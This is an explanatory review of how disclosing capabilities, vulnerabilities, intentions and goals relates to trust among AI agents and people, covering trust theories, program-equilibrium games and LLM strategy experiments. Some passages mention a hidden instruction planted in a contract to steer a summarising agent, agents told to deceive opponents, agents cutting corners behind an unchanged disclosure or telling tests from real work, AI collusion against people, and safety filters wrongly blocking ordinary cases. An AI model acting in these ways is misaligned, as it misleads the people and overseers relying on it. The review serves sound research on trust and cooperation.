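# Transparency about Capabilities, Vulnerabilities, Intentions and Goals among AI Systems and People, and Its Link to Trust

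## What is disclosed, between whom, and what trust means

Transparency between AI systems and people is the degree to which one party can learn what another can do, where it fails, what it plans to do next and what outcome it is working towards. The parties are AI agents (language models running inside software that gives them tools and a goal), the people who use those agents or work beside them, and the organisations that build or run the agents. It is hard to judge the common claim that disclosing these things supports trust without knowing who discloses what to whom, and what would count as trust.

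*Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (Mittal, 2026) gives an invented case in which a planning agent has to review a contract within a budget. The planner splits up the job and searches a registry of available agents for one that can summarise the indemnification clauses, which settle which party covers the other's losses. It finds an agent that lists exactly that skill. The agent accepts the task and within seconds returns a well-organised summary, which the planner adds to the final document. The summary is wrong, but there is no error message or timeout, and the format is fine. The second agent uses a smaller, cheaper model that writes convincing legal prose but does not reliably keep track of who has to indemnify whom.

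Mittal calls this failure "confident-wrong". It need not involve dishonesty, since an agent can faithfully report a mistaken belief about its own competence. Unlike a crash, a confident-wrong answer goes unnoticed unless somebody checks it.

### Four things the agent could have disclosed

Capability is what an entity can do, and how reliably, under stated conditions. The registry entry gave only the name of a skill. Mittal sketches a fuller entry for an agent that summarises indemnification clauses. It gives a reliability of about 0.91, measured on a named benchmark of stated size and date, with accuracy falling beyond roughly 8,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process). The entry applies to version 3.2 of the underlying model and is valid for thirty days. Most of the useful information is in these conditions. A provider can swap the model behind an unchanged listing, so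 a figure without a version or an expiry date may describe a model the agent no longer uses.

A vulnerability is a known weakness that makes an entity fail or lets others exploit it. Examples are the drop in accuracy on long contracts and the tendency to confuse the parties. A more serious vulnerability would be an agent's tendency to obey instructions hidden in the text it reads, because the other side's lawyers could plant a sentence in the contract to steer the summary. Both the planner and those lawyers would want to know about this weakness.

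An intention is what an entity plans to do next. In a longer version of Mittal's example, one agent extracts obligations and delegates the summary to a second, which calls a third to resolve cross-references. If each is right 85% of the time and their failures are independent, the final answer is right only about 61% of the time (0.85 × 0.85 × 0.85). Mittal concedes that independence is an idealisation, because agents often share training data and fail on the same inputs. Still, a planner that knew its helper intended to delegate could have allowed for the added risk of error.

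A goal is the outcome an entity's plans are meant to achieve. The summarising agent might aim for an accurate summary, or for a passable one that uses as little computing as possible, and these goals lead to different summaries when a clause is difficult. The company behind the agent also has goals, such as being paid for each call. *Enhancing Trust in LLM-Based AI Automation Agents* (Schwartz, Yaeli and Shlomov, 2023) lists the goals of both the agent and the vendor that built it among the things to share with users.

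In Mittal's case, the first two disclosures would have given the planner nearly all the protection it needed. Nothing in the story suggests that the agent had any goal other than producing a good summary, so stating that goal honestly would have left the planner just as exposed.

### Who discloses to whom

Transparency depends on who receives the information as much as on what is disclosed. In *Re-Framing Transparency, Interpretability, and Explainability for Multi-Agent Systems*, Woodgate, Collins and colleagues define something as transparent to a particular observer to the degree that this observer can observe the relevant information about it. The same agent can therefore be transparent to its developer and opaque to the planner that assigns it tasks.

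Agents disclose information to each other mostly through machine-readable files. Under the Agent2Agent (A2A) protocol, an agent advertises its skills in an agent card; under the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a server publishes descriptions of its tools. Mittal compares the two formats and finds that both cover how to invoke a skill, but neither has a field for reliability, the evidence behind a claim, or the date when the claim becomes outdated. Woodgate and colleagues point out that agents with aligned incentives gain from transparency because it helps them cooperate, while an agent with opposed aims may act in ways that obscure its plans or mislead others about them.

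Some disclosures go from an agent to a person. In the contract case, the planner should have told whoever commissioned the review which paragraphs it had delegated and that nobody had checked them, but it did not. An agent that acts for a person often knows more than the person does, which makes it hard for that person to tell whether the agent is serving their interests.

People disclose things to agents as well. Israelsen and Ahmed (2018), in *Dave...I can assure you ...that it's going to be all right*, use the term "intent frame" for the goals, plans, constraints and values that a user wants an autonomous system to respect. For a contract review, this would include which side the client is on, because a summary for the indemnifying party should stress different clauses from one for the party being indemnified. People also have capabilities and vulnerabilities to disclose. An agent that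 hands a doubtful clause to a human reviewer needs information about whether the reviewer understands contract law and has time to review the clause that day.

In the last direction, developers disclose information to the public or an authority, usually about a whole model or product rather than one task. Woodgate and colleagues list the general public, users, developers, companies and regulators as groups with separate transparency requirements. For example, a regulator might need the full results of a security test, while a buyer might need one line about contract length.

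Most of these relationships also involve trust. *Trust in AI* (Afroogh, Akbari and colleagues, 2024) reviews literature on people's trust in machines, machines' trust in people, and trust between machines.

### Trust, and trust that fits

Trust is willingness to rely on another entity when its failure or bad faith would do harm. This follows a definition from management research in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995), which defines trust as a party's willingness to be vulnerable to another's actions, expecting the other to do something that matters to the first party, whether or not the first party can monitor or control the other.

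Two distinctions drawn by Mayer and colleagues complicate the claim that disclosure supports trust. The first is between trust and predictability. Employees can predict that a boss who always "shoots the messenger" will punish them for bad news, so nobody will risk bringing it to him. Similarly, an agent that declared it would slant its summaries towards the highest bidder would be transparent and predictable, but a sensible planner would refuse to use it. The second distinction is between trust and cooperation, since people can work with someone they distrust if outside controls remove the risk. A planner that could see and verify every step of the summary would hardly need to trust the other agent, so past some point transparency may replace trust rather than support it.

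Trustworthiness is how far an entity deserves reliance. Calibrated trust, an idea from research on automation, is trust that rises and falls with trustworthiness. *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See, describes two ways trust can be poorly calibrated. Overtrust is trust that exceeds what a system can do, and it leads to misuse. For example, the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Distrust is trust that falls short of what a system can do, and it can lead people to reject a good tool, as some paper-mill operators did with automated controllers.

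Calibration can also be fine or coarse. A planner that relies on the summarising agent for short contracts but avoids it for long ones has what Lee and See call functional specificity. If it also reduces its reliance on the day the provider swaps the model, its trust has temporal specificity. An honest disclosure will therefore often lower trust. If the registry entry had included "often confuses the parties", the planner would rightly have chosen another agent. The claim that disclosure supports trust is worth defending only if it means calibrated trust.

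### Three accounts of what trust rests on

Mayer and colleagues attribute trustworthiness to ability, benevolence and integrity. Ability is skill in a specific domain, so a colleague may deserve trust with analysis but not with an important customer. Benevolence is how much the trusted party wants to do good to the truster, aside from any profit motive. Integrity is adherence to principles that the truster finds acceptable. The three can vary independently. A mentor with great skill and integrity may have no attachment to a particular junior employee, who would then be unwise to confess mistakes to that mentor. Mayer and colleagues also propose that integrity matters most early in a relationship, because evidence of benevolence takes time to build up. If this holds for AI agents, a planning agent that encounters a helper agent only once, through a registry, may never get that evidence.

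Lee and See applied the scheme to machines, using three bases of trust that Lee and Neville Moray had identified earlier. Performance is what the automation does and how reliably it does it. Process is how the automation works and whether its algorithms suit the situation. Purpose is why its designers built it and whether they intended it for the present use.

The third account comes from research on software agents. Castelfranchi and Falcone's *Principles of Trust for MAS. Cognitive Anatomy, Social Importance, and Quantification* (1998; MAS stands for multi-agent systems) analyses trust as a mental state made up of specific beliefs and goals, and derives a degree of trust from them. Their *Trust Is Much More than Subjective Probability* (2000) defends this analysis against economists who reduce trust to an estimate of risk. For example, an anxious father whose daughter is to walk home with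 a schoolmate asks his son what the schoolmate is like, not how probable an assault is. On this account, trust consists of beliefs about the other's capabilities, willingness, persistence, morality and goals, and any probability is derived from those beliefs.

The distinction matters because doubts about competence and doubts about willingness call for different precautions. Suppose a planner uses two agents that each return a correct summary 80% of the time. One fails on long contracts, so the planner can send it shorter pieces. The other slants its summaries in favour of whoever pays its operator, and shorter pieces will not help. The planner could not tell the two apart from their reliability figures alone, but could if the first disclosed its vulnerability and the second its goal.

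The four disclosures map onto the three accounts roughly as follows.

| Disclosure | Mayer and colleagues | Lee and See | Castelfranchi and Falcone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Ability | Performance | Belief in competence |
| Vulnerability | Limits of ability | Performance and process | Doubt about competence, or about the circumstances |
| Intention | Integrity, if acts then match words | Process | Belief in willingness and persistence |
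| Goal | Benevolence | Purpose | Beliefs about motives and goals |

The row for intention fits worst. Lee and See put "intentions" under purpose when they sort earlier theories into their scheme, but there the word means something close to motives, whereas a plan for the next few steps is closer to process. Integrity is also an awkward fit, because no statement can establish it. Mayer and colleagues tie it to consistent past conduct, credible reports from others and a match between words and actions, so a disclosed intention becomes evidence of integrity only after somebody has seen what the entity did next.

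### Whether an AI system has intentions

Half of the table assumes that an AI system has intentions and goals to disclose, which some writers deny. Lee and See state that "automation lacks intentionality". They see this as a basic difficulty in extending trust from people to machines, because trust between people centrally involves loyalty and benevolence, which depend on intentions. They add that a machine does embody its designers' intentions, and that people may attribute motives to it anyway, especially once it talks. On this view, a question about an agent's goals is a question about the company that built it.

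That position suits an autopilot better than it suits the planner in Mittal's story. The planner's developers presumably wanted it to review contracts. Nobody at the company decided that it should hand the indemnification clauses to that particular stranger that day, and a full account of the designers' intentions would not have revealed that handover. Some writers' definitions do not require a mind. Mayer and colleagues' definition of trust requires only that the trusted party "is perceived to act and react with volition". Israelsen and Ahmed define an artificially intelligent agent partly by its acting on a goal, whether internal or external.

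For questions about disclosure, it is enough to define intention and goal behaviourally. An agent's intention is the course of action it will take next unless interrupted, so far as an observer can predict this from its conduct, written plan or internal workings. Its goal is the outcome its actions keep converging on when circumstances change. If the planner's first choice of helper disappears from the registry and the planner picks another, or does the summary itself, then the summary was the goal and hiring that helper was only a means. These definitions leave open whether the agent experiences anything.

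Defining an AI system's goals and benevolence by its behaviour has two drawbacks. First, behaviour usually fits more than one goal. An agent that returns good summaries may be aiming at accuracy or at the caller's approval, and an observer can tell which only in cases where an accurate answer would displease the caller. Second, benevolence comes to mean reliably acting in someone's favour rather than wanting to do them good. Anyone who thinks trust requires that desire will have to look for it in the developer.

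### Disclosure and explicit assessment

A disclosure, such as the registry entry, is an entity's own statement about itself, whether or not anyone has checked it. An explicit assessment is a test or inspection with a stated method, result and margin of error, which others can examine. The planner could have run a crude assessment by sending over a clause for which it already had a correct summary, which Mittal calls a challenge. A single challenge is weak evidence, because an agent that is right only 60% of the time will pass it 60% of the time. The same agent will pass five independent challenges in a row only about 8% of the time. An independent party could instead test the agent thoroughly and sign a statement of what it found, called an attestation, which many callers can use.

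Israelsen and Ahmed make a related distinction between "hard" assurances, which are structured evidence that a system meets its design specifications, and "soft" assurances, which are meant to affect a user's trust. Hard assurances are used for certification, and users often cannot understand them. Soft assurances reach users, but the definition does not require them to be backed by evidence.

A provider can disclose without assessing, as happened in the registry, or assess without disclosing what it found. A company that listed the skill after its own tests showed that its model mixes up the parties would be more to blame than one that never tested. Capabilities are the easiest to assess because a tester can prepare questions with known answers, whereas testers have no comparable set of answers for goals.

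Writers hold five views about what the planner was missing. The first is that mutual openness makes cooperation possible, because entities that can see each other's plans and goals can commit to joint work that strangers would avoid. The second is that disclosure should help users rely on an AI system only as far as its abilities justify, which researchers test by experiment. Mittal holds the third view, that claims earn trust only when someone can check them, because free and unchecked advertising lets unreliable agents drive out reliable ones. The fourth is that an agent's record and who answers for its failures matter more than anything it or its maker states. The fifth is that some information should stay hidden, because publishing a weakness also informs people who would exploit it.

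## The view that mutual openness makes cooperation possible

Two parties can fail to cooperate even when both would gain from it and neither doubts the other's ability, because each expects the other to cheat. People who argue for mutual openness think it can remove this obstacle. If one party can see how the other makes decisions, it can choose to help only if it sees that the other will cooperate, which gives the other a reason not to cheat.

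The argument matters most for agents that act on somebody's behalf. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, point out that developers cannot get agents to cooperate simply by training them all to be generous. An agent with access to somebody's bank account should not give the money away, and an agent that negotiates a contract should not split the difference when its client could get better terms. For such agents to cooperate, each must benefit from doing so. Game theorists have found that access to the other side's decision rule can make cooperation benefit each agent, even where cheating would otherwise always be the better choice.

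### Why a promise is not enough

Suppose two companies' agents, A and B, agree to check each other's contract summaries. A careful check uses computing time that the checker's owner pays for, and an agent can save that cost by approving the summary unread. Each owner gets 3 points if both agents check carefully and 1 point if both approve unread. If only one agent checks carefully, its owner gets 0 points and the other owner, who receives a careful check without paying for one, gets 5. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, the standard model of cooperation under temptation. Checking carefully is cooperating, and approving unread is defecting. Each cell below gives the points for A's owner and then B's.

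| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B cooperates, A gets 3 points by cooperating and 5 by defecting. If B defects, A gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. A does better by defecting in both cases, so it does not need to guess what B will do. B faces the same choice, so both defect and get 1 point each, although they could have had 3 each by cooperating. Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, a combination of choices in which neither player can gain by changing only its own choice.

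A promise by A to cooperate does not help, because even if B believes it, B still gets 5 by defecting and only 3 by cooperating. If A were perfectly open about a fixed intention to cooperate, it would be worse off, because B could then defect without any risk. Openness helps only if A reveals a rule under which its cooperation depends on B's.

### Programs that read each other

In *Program equilibrium* (2004), Moshe Tennenholtz has each player submit a program instead of choosing an action. Each program receives the other's source code as input and then cooperates or defects. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) illustrate the idea in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* with Tennenholtz's CliqueBot, which cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. If both players submit CliqueBot, both programs cooperate.

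1. A's copy compares B's text with its own, finds that they match, and cooperates.
2. B's copy does the same, so each player gets 3.
3. If A switches to any other program, B's copy finds a mismatch and defects.
4. A's new program can then get 0 by cooperating or 1 by defecting, and both are less than 3.

B is in the same position, so neither player gains by switching. A pair of programs with this property is called a program equilibrium. A cannot get the 5 points for cheating, because B's program would have to cooperate with a program that defects, and CliqueBot cooperates only with copies of itself. When A changes its program, A also changes what B does, which was not possible when the players chose actions directly.

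The players in this game cannot make false disclosures, since the code the other side reads is the code that runs. Even so, cooperation is not guaranteed. No program can get more than 1 against a program that always defects, so two programs that always defect are also in equilibrium. Duclaux and colleagues prove more generally that any equilibrium of the original game in which nobody randomises remains an equilibrium, however much the players can see.

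### Recognising a partner that is written differently

CliqueBot is fragile because it cooperates only when the two programs' texts match. If two companies give the same rule to different programmers, and one programmer names a variable "other" while the second names it "opponent", both programs defect even though they follow the same rule. Glass (2026), in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, notes that any rewrite breaks this kind of cooperation, even one that leaves the program's behaviour unchanged. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) also describes these early constructions as brittle.

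One repair is DupocBot ("defect unless proof of cooperation"), a program that Andrew Critch, Michael Dennis and Stuart Russell studied in *Cooperative and Uncooperative Institution Designs* (2022). It searches for a mathematical proof, up to a fixed length, that the other program will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and otherwise defects. The search fails against a program that always defects, because a sound proof system cannot prove a false statement. It succeeds against a program that always cooperates if the length limit is high enough, and both programs then cooperate. No program can exploit DupocBot, because it cooperates only when it has proved that the other program will too.

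Two copies of DupocBot cooperate with each other, but the reason is harder to see. Each cooperates only if it can prove that the other cooperates, which seems to require an endless chain of proofs about proofs. Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in logic, removes the need for such a chain. The theorem applies when a formal system can prove that a certain statement would be true if it had a proof. The system can then prove the statement itself. Here, the statement is "DupocBot cooperates with DupocBot". If a short enough proof of it exists, each copy will find the proof and cooperate, which makes the statement true. The proof system can verify that reasoning, so it can prove the statement. A version of the theorem for proofs of limited length guarantees that the search succeeds once the limit is large enough. Both copies then cooperate and get 3, and a player who switches programs cannot get 5 because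 DupocBot cannot be exploited.

Small changes to such a rule can have surprising effects. CupodBot cooperates unless it finds a proof that the other program will defect. Two copies of it defect against each other, even though its rule sounds friendlier than DupocBot's, because Löb's theorem now makes "CupodBot defects against CupodBot" provable. Critch and colleagues left open what happens when DupocBot meets CupodBot, and Duclaux and colleagues settled it for the proof system they use. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout DupocBot's code produces CupodBot, and this symmetry forces the two programs to take opposite actions. CupodBot cannot exploit DupocBot, so DupocBot must be the one that defects. It gets 5 and CupodBot gets 0. A person who had read only a one-line description of each rule would probably not have predicted this.

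Duclaux and colleagues also consider the search for proofs computationally impractical, and they worked out what the programs do by proving theorems instead of running them. DupocBot may also fail to recognise some partners that would cooperate. A program may cooperate only because its own search for a proof failed, and proving that a search fails can require a longer proof than the search itself allowed. Whether DupocBot can find such a proof within its limit depends on an unsolved problem in logic.

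A program can also find out what the other will do by simulating it. If both programs always do this, they never finish, because each simulation starts another. In *Robust program equilibrium* (2019), Caspar Oesterheld lets the chain stop at random. With some small probability the program cooperates without running a simulation, and otherwise it simulates the other program and copies its answer. If that probability is 5%, the chain ends after about twenty steps on average. When two such programs meet, the last simulation in the chain cooperates and every earlier one copies it, so both programs cooperate. A program that always defects against this one averages only 1.2 points (0.05 × 5 + 0.95 × 1), compared with 3 for mutual cooperation.

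Simulation still works after any rewriting that leaves behaviour unchanged, but it has drawbacks. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* cites work by Kovařík and colleagues (2023) on players who can give up some of their payoff to simulate each other. Simulation can lead to cooperation if distrust is the only obstacle, but it can also leave players worse off by making new threats possible. For example, a player who can predict that the other would give in to a threat has a reason to make one.

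Programmers did badly when they tried to use each other's code in practice. An open tournament in 2013 gave every program its opponent's source code. Glass reports that attempts to analyse the code failed so thoroughly that the top three programs ignored it and played at random. A successor tournament gave entrants a built-in way to simulate the opponent safely.

### When each side sees only part of the other

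AI agents rarely see each other's complete code. A planning agent may be able to send another agent test questions without seeing its weights, the learned numbers that determine a language model's behaviour. Or it may know only which family of models the other belongs to. Duclaux and colleagues describe such cases with a transparency map, which takes the program a player submitted and returns the opponent's beliefs about it, as probabilities over all the programs the player could have submitted. If the map always puts probability 1 on the true program, the players are fully open to each other. If it returns the same probabilities whatever the player submits, the opponent learns nothing.

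In this model, a program that receives probabilities instead of code adds up the probabilities of the possible opponents it would cooperate with, and cooperates if the total reaches a caution threshold between 0 and 1. If DupocBot is told there is a 70% chance that its opponent is a program it would cooperate with and a 30% chance that the opponent always defects, it cooperates with a threshold of 0.6 but defects with a threshold of 0.8. DupocBot is no longer safe from exploitation here, because with the lower threshold it gets 0 whenever its opponent is the defector.

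Partial information about the other program helps only if it depends on how that program behaves. Duclaux and colleagues say that a player has "undetectable deviations" if it can always replace its program with another that looks the same to the opponent and takes whatever action the player wants. They prove that if both players can do this, openness does not change which outcomes are possible in equilibria without randomising. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the only such outcome is still mutual defection.

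Suppose there were an equilibrium in which both players cooperate. One player could substitute a program that looks the same but defects. The opponent would receive the same information as before and still cooperate, so the first player's payoff would rise from 3 to 5, which contradicts the assumption of equilibrium. The argument applies to each player separately, so openness has to be mutual for cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma. If even one player can deviate undetectably, that player will defect, and the other then does best by defecting too.

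The theorem suggests judging any proposed disclosure by whether the agent could behave differently while the disclosure stayed the same. An agent card fails this standard because a provider can tell the model behind it to cut corners without changing the card. An agent's statement of its own goals fails for the same reason. Test results are better evidence, but only if the agent cannot tell a test from real work.

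### How much openness cooperation needs

Duclaux and colleagues then ran experiments with a library of eight programs. One always cooperates and another always defects. Four decide by simulating how the opponent treats simple programs such as those two, and the last two are DupocBot and CupodBot. The payoffs were 3 for exploiting the other player, 2 for mutual cooperation, 0 for mutual defection and −1 for being exploited. These numbers differ from 5, 3, 1 and 0, but their order is the same, so the temptation to defect remains.

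The researchers computed every equilibrium, including those with randomised choices, of the fully transparent game in which players choose programs from this library. In one group of equilibria both players always cooperate, and in another they always defect. A single equilibrium falls between these groups, with both players cooperating 11 times out of 18. DupocBot is the only program that appears in every fully cooperative equilibrium, where each player chooses it with a probability of at least 1/9.

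To find out which equilibrium a population would reach, the researchers used replicator dynamics, a simulation in which programs meet at random and those that earn more than average become more common. They started 1,000 populations with random mixtures of the eight programs, and all of them ended in full cooperation. DupocBot survived in every population, usually alongside the program that always cooperates and another that copies how its opponent treats the one that always cooperates. When the researchers added one program that defects only against DupocBot and another that defects only against CupodBot, 97.5% of populations still reached full cooperation.

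For partial transparency, the researchers generated beliefs from either behavioural signals, which make opponents that act alike hard for a program to tell apart, or syntactic signals, which make opponents with similar code hard to tell apart. They measured transparency as the share of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the signal removes on average, from 0 (no information) to 1 (certain identification). They tested 101 levels, and the table shows the lowest at which a fully cooperative equilibrium existed.

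| Caution threshold | Behavioural signals | Syntactic signals |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

Full cooperation appears abruptly as transparency increases. With behavioural signals and a caution threshold of 0.8, every equilibrium at a transparency of 0.47 is mutual defection. At 0.48, a fully cooperative equilibrium appears, and every simulated population reached it. Below the critical level, populations settled on mutual defection, except in three narrow ranges of transparency where they kept cycling and both players cooperated about a fifth of the time.

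More cautious programs need more information, which is unsurprising because the caution threshold more or less builds this in. The more interesting result is that populations reached full cooperation every time it was available, even though mutual defection was always an equilibrium too. The finding of a single critical level of transparency is less secure, because two pairings in the library depend on the unsolved logic problem about failed searches. The main results assume that DupocBot does not find the proofs in question. If it does find them, high transparency still leads to full cooperation, but at high caution levels cooperation also appears at some low levels of transparency and disappears at the levels in between.

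The set-up also favours cooperation because both players have the same quality of information and the same caution threshold, and neither can tamper with the signal the other receives. Duclaux and colleagues are concerned about AIs cooperating against people's interests, so they do not present the result as good news.

### Language models that read and write programs

Until recently, people wrote the programs in these games. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner tested whether language models can both read and write them instead. For the reading test, they collected 239 programs that play the Prisoner's Dilemma repeatedly. Models had to predict from the code whether each program would cooperate for ten rounds in a row with a partner that always cooperates. OpenAI's o4-mini did best, predicting 87.6% correctly. Its score fell only to 84.2% when they replaced all the names in the code with meaningless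 strings, so it was not simply recognising famous strategies by their labels. Programs that make random choices were harder to predict.

The models tested date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones probably do better. An error rate of one in eight would still be a problem for an agent with money at stake. The test was also fairly easy, since the programs came from a research library rather than from opponents trying to mislead a reader.

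For the writing test, agents based on the model Kimi-K2 played two games over ten matches. One was the Prisoner's Dilemma, with ten rounds per match. The other was the Coin Game, in which players move around a grid, gain a point for collecting a coin of their own colour and lose two points when the opponent takes one. Before each match, each agent read its opponent's previous Python program and then wrote a new one of its own. Each new program could also read the code of the program it was playing against. The researchers told some agents only to maximise their score, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and others to use deception where it helped.

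The agents instructed to deceive did not substantially outscore their opponents, and the cooperative agents lost only moderately to the other types. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then fed the average scores into replicator dynamics to model which types would spread over time. In the Coin Game, the agents that simply maximised their score drove out both other types. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, populations could settle on either the cooperative or the deceptive type, even though all the code was open.

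It is also unclear how much of the cooperation came from openness. The agents' programs used the opponent's code most in the first match and much less afterwards, when they relied on the history of play instead. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the agents moved towards simple variants of tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move and can sustain cooperation in repeated games without access to any code. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner cite an earlier experiment, *Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents* (Hutter, 2020), in which transparent agents that learned by trial and error did not converge on cooperation.

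### Strategies in plain language

Glass replaces the code with plain English. In the ordinary dictator game, one player decides how to divide a sum of money and the other has to accept. In Glass's version, each player's strategy is a short document, and the dictator's decision can depend on the recipient's document. The dictator either shares the endowment of 60 equally or takes all of it. A language model, Claude Opus 4.6, reads both documents and works out what the dictator's strategy requires. Nobody plays the same opponent repeatedly, so cooperation cannot come from a history of play.

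Glass assumes that extra money matters less the more a player already has, and values an amount *v* at ln(1 + *v*). Taking everything is then worth ln 61 ≈ 4.11 to the dictator, and sharing is worth ln 31 ≈ 3.43. The dictator therefore loses about 0.68 by sharing, while the recipient gains 3.43, so being shared with once makes up for sharing about five times (5.07).

Nine strategies played against each other and against themselves in both roles, which required 81 decisions.

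| Strategy | When it shares | Total score |
|---|---|---|
| Mirror | If the recipient would share with it | 59.1 |
| Cooperation coalition | If the recipient is cooperative but not unconditionally generous | 59.0 |
| Chivalry | If the recipient would share with an unconditional cooperator | 57.7 |
| Conditional cooperator | If the recipient follows norms of reciprocity | 56.3 |
| Anti-exploiter | If the recipient seems cooperative or kind | 55.6 |
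| Universalizability | If copies of the recipient would share with each other | 55.6 |
| Intelligence | If the recipient's decisions depend in a non-trivial way on whom it faces | 52.9 |
| Generous | Always | 48.1 |
| Selfish | Never | 40.4 |

Selfish came last because only Generous shared with it. Generous did little better, since it gave nine shares and received five. For each of the bottom six strategies, some other strategy in the pool did at least as well against every opponent and better against at least one. That was not true of the top three, which all share only under certain conditions.

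Openness did not always produce cooperation, even between strategies that favour it. Cooperation coalition and Chivalry take from each other, though each reads the other's document correctly. Cooperation coalition takes from Generous because unconditional generosity keeps selfishness profitable, while Chivalry takes from anyone who would take from Generous. Both hold that cooperators deserve a share and defectors do not, but they disagree about how to treat Generous, and reading each other's documents reveals that disagreement without resolving it.

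To check whether the results depended on the adjudicating model, Glass had two others decide the same 81 cases. GPT-5.6 Sol agreed with the original on 79 and Claude Fable 5 on 78. The disagreements concerned borderline cases, such as whether Anti-exploiter counts as too generous for Cooperation coalition. (Claude Fable 5's safety filters blocked eight of its cases by mistake, and an older Claude model decided those.)

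This agreement shows that the documents are readable, but the models may still share a bias. When Mirror meets Mirror, the rule "share if the other would share with me" is satisfied if both share or if both take, and logic does not favour either outcome. The adjudicator chose sharing, which Glass defends as what someone writing a reciprocal strategy most likely intended. Mirror's success therefore depends partly on a charitable reader. Models that learned from similar texts could all be charitable in the same way, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

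The result also depends on how the players value money. Glass finds that cooperating has the advantage if half the endowment is worth more than half as much as the whole. Under the logarithmic formula, half the endowment is worth about 84% as much as the whole. For a player who values every unit of money equally, as a company's purchasing agent might well do, it is worth only half as much, and the advantage disappears.

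### What the games leave out

Two decades after Tennenholtz's paper, Hammond, Chan, Clifton and colleagues reviewed this line of work in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025). They accept that agents able to read each other's code could trust each other more and reach better outcomes, but write that this kind of transparency "has yet to find practical applications". They also think simulation still needs to be studied among strategic agents in the real world. Duclaux and colleagues likewise think much work remains before the theory fits realistic settings.

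Duclaux and colleagues see the gap between toy programs and large neural networks as the main difficulty. DupocBot's decision rule is a few lines long, while a language model's is spread over billions of weights that another agent cannot simply read. They hope that research on the internal workings of neural networks will help identify features that other agents could use to predict a model's behaviour.

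The games also assume that players act on the rule they disclose. CliqueBot's text is the program that runs, and Glass's adjudicator applies each document as written. But the operator of a commercial agent can show one set of instructions and run another, or change the instructions later. Cryptographic systems can commit a party to a particular program, but *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* cautions that they introduce security risks. The players also know each other's payoffs, whereas in bargaining each side often has good reason to keep its own private.

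Finally, openness about decision rules helps when an agent might be unwilling to cooperate, but not when it is incompetent. The summarising agent in Mittal's contract case would still have got its summary wrong even if it had come with a valid proof that it would cooperate.

The approach probably has the best chance of working where a short program makes the important decision and language models do the rest. The two companies whose agents check each other's summaries could use a program that releases the two checks only after both have arrived. Both companies could read the program, and neither could change it alone. It would prevent either company from receiving a check without sending one, but it could not distinguish a careful check from an approval given without reading the summary.

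## The view that disclosure should fit people's reliance to what a system can do

Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, care more about whether a system does its job well than about whether it will cooperate. With the contract summariser, they would ask whether its user accepts the good summaries and catches the bad ones. For them, disclosure has worked if people's reliance matches what the system can do, even if people trust it less. In the US Army Research Laboratory report *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014) explicitly say they do not expect trust to rise with transparency.

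### When an answer is worth checking

Suppose a wrong summary costs its user $100, and a check that finds and corrects every error costs $10. If the agent is right with probability *p*, accepting a summary unchecked costs $100 × (1 − *p*) on average, while checking always costs $10. The two costs are equal when *p* is 0.90, so the user should check when *p* is lower and accept the summary unchecked when *p* is higher.

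Mittal's fuller registry entry gave a reliability of about 0.91. At that reliability, accepting the agent's summaries unchecked costs 9 on average, slightly less than the 10 it costs to check, but this holds only for contracts short enough for the figure to apply. The threshold rises with the stakes, so if a wrong summary costs 1,000, the user should check any agent whose reliability is below 0.99. The threshold also depends on how well the reviewer checks. A reviewer who catches only half the errors saves 50 × (1 − *p*) by checking, which exceeds the cost of 10 only when reliability is below 0.80.

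The rule can also be used to calculate the loss from badly calibrated trust. A user who believes an agent is 95% reliable when it is really 80% reliable will skip a check that costs 10 and lose 20 on average, a net loss of 10 per summary from over-trust. A user who believes an agent is 85% reliable when it is really 98% reliable will spend 10 on a check that prevents an average loss of only 2, so under-trust wastes 8. With these costs, under-trust can never waste more than 10 per summary, but over-trust in a useless agent can lose 90. A mistaken belief causes no loss if it doesn't change the user's decision. For example, someone who thinks a 95% reliable agent is 99% reliable would accept its summaries either way.

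Disclosure can help a user by raising or lowering their reliance. For example, a user might get half of their summaries from each of two agents and be unable to tell which agent produced which.

| Reliability of the two agents | Without disclosure | Average cost | With disclosure | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 and 0.80 | Checks everything, since the average is 0.89 | 10 | Checks only the weaker agent | 6 |
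| 0.98 and 0.84 | Accepts everything, since the average is 0.91 | 9 | Checks only the weaker agent | 6 |

Disclosure raises the share of summaries that the user accepts unchecked from none to half in the top row, and lowers it from all to half in the bottom row. The user benefits in both cases, but anyone who measured only how often the user relied on the agents would consider the second disclosure a failure.

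Chen and colleagues classify each decision by whether the system's advice was right and whether the operator accepted it.

| | Operator accepts | Operator rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Advice is right | Hit (proper use) | Miss (disuse) |
| Advice is wrong | False alarm (misuse) | Correct rejection (proper disuse) |

They add another outcome, in which the operator rejects wrong advice but replaces it with something else that is wrong. A good display should increase both hits and correct rejections. If hits and false alarms rise together, the display has only made people more likely to accept advice, whether or not it is right.

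### The agent transparency model

Chen and colleagues also proposed the Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency (SAT) model. It draws on Mica Endsley's theory of situation awareness, which divides a person's grasp of a changing situation into perceiving its elements, understanding what they mean together, and projecting what will happen next. The SAT model sets out what an agent should disclose so that its operator can be aware of the agent in all three ways.

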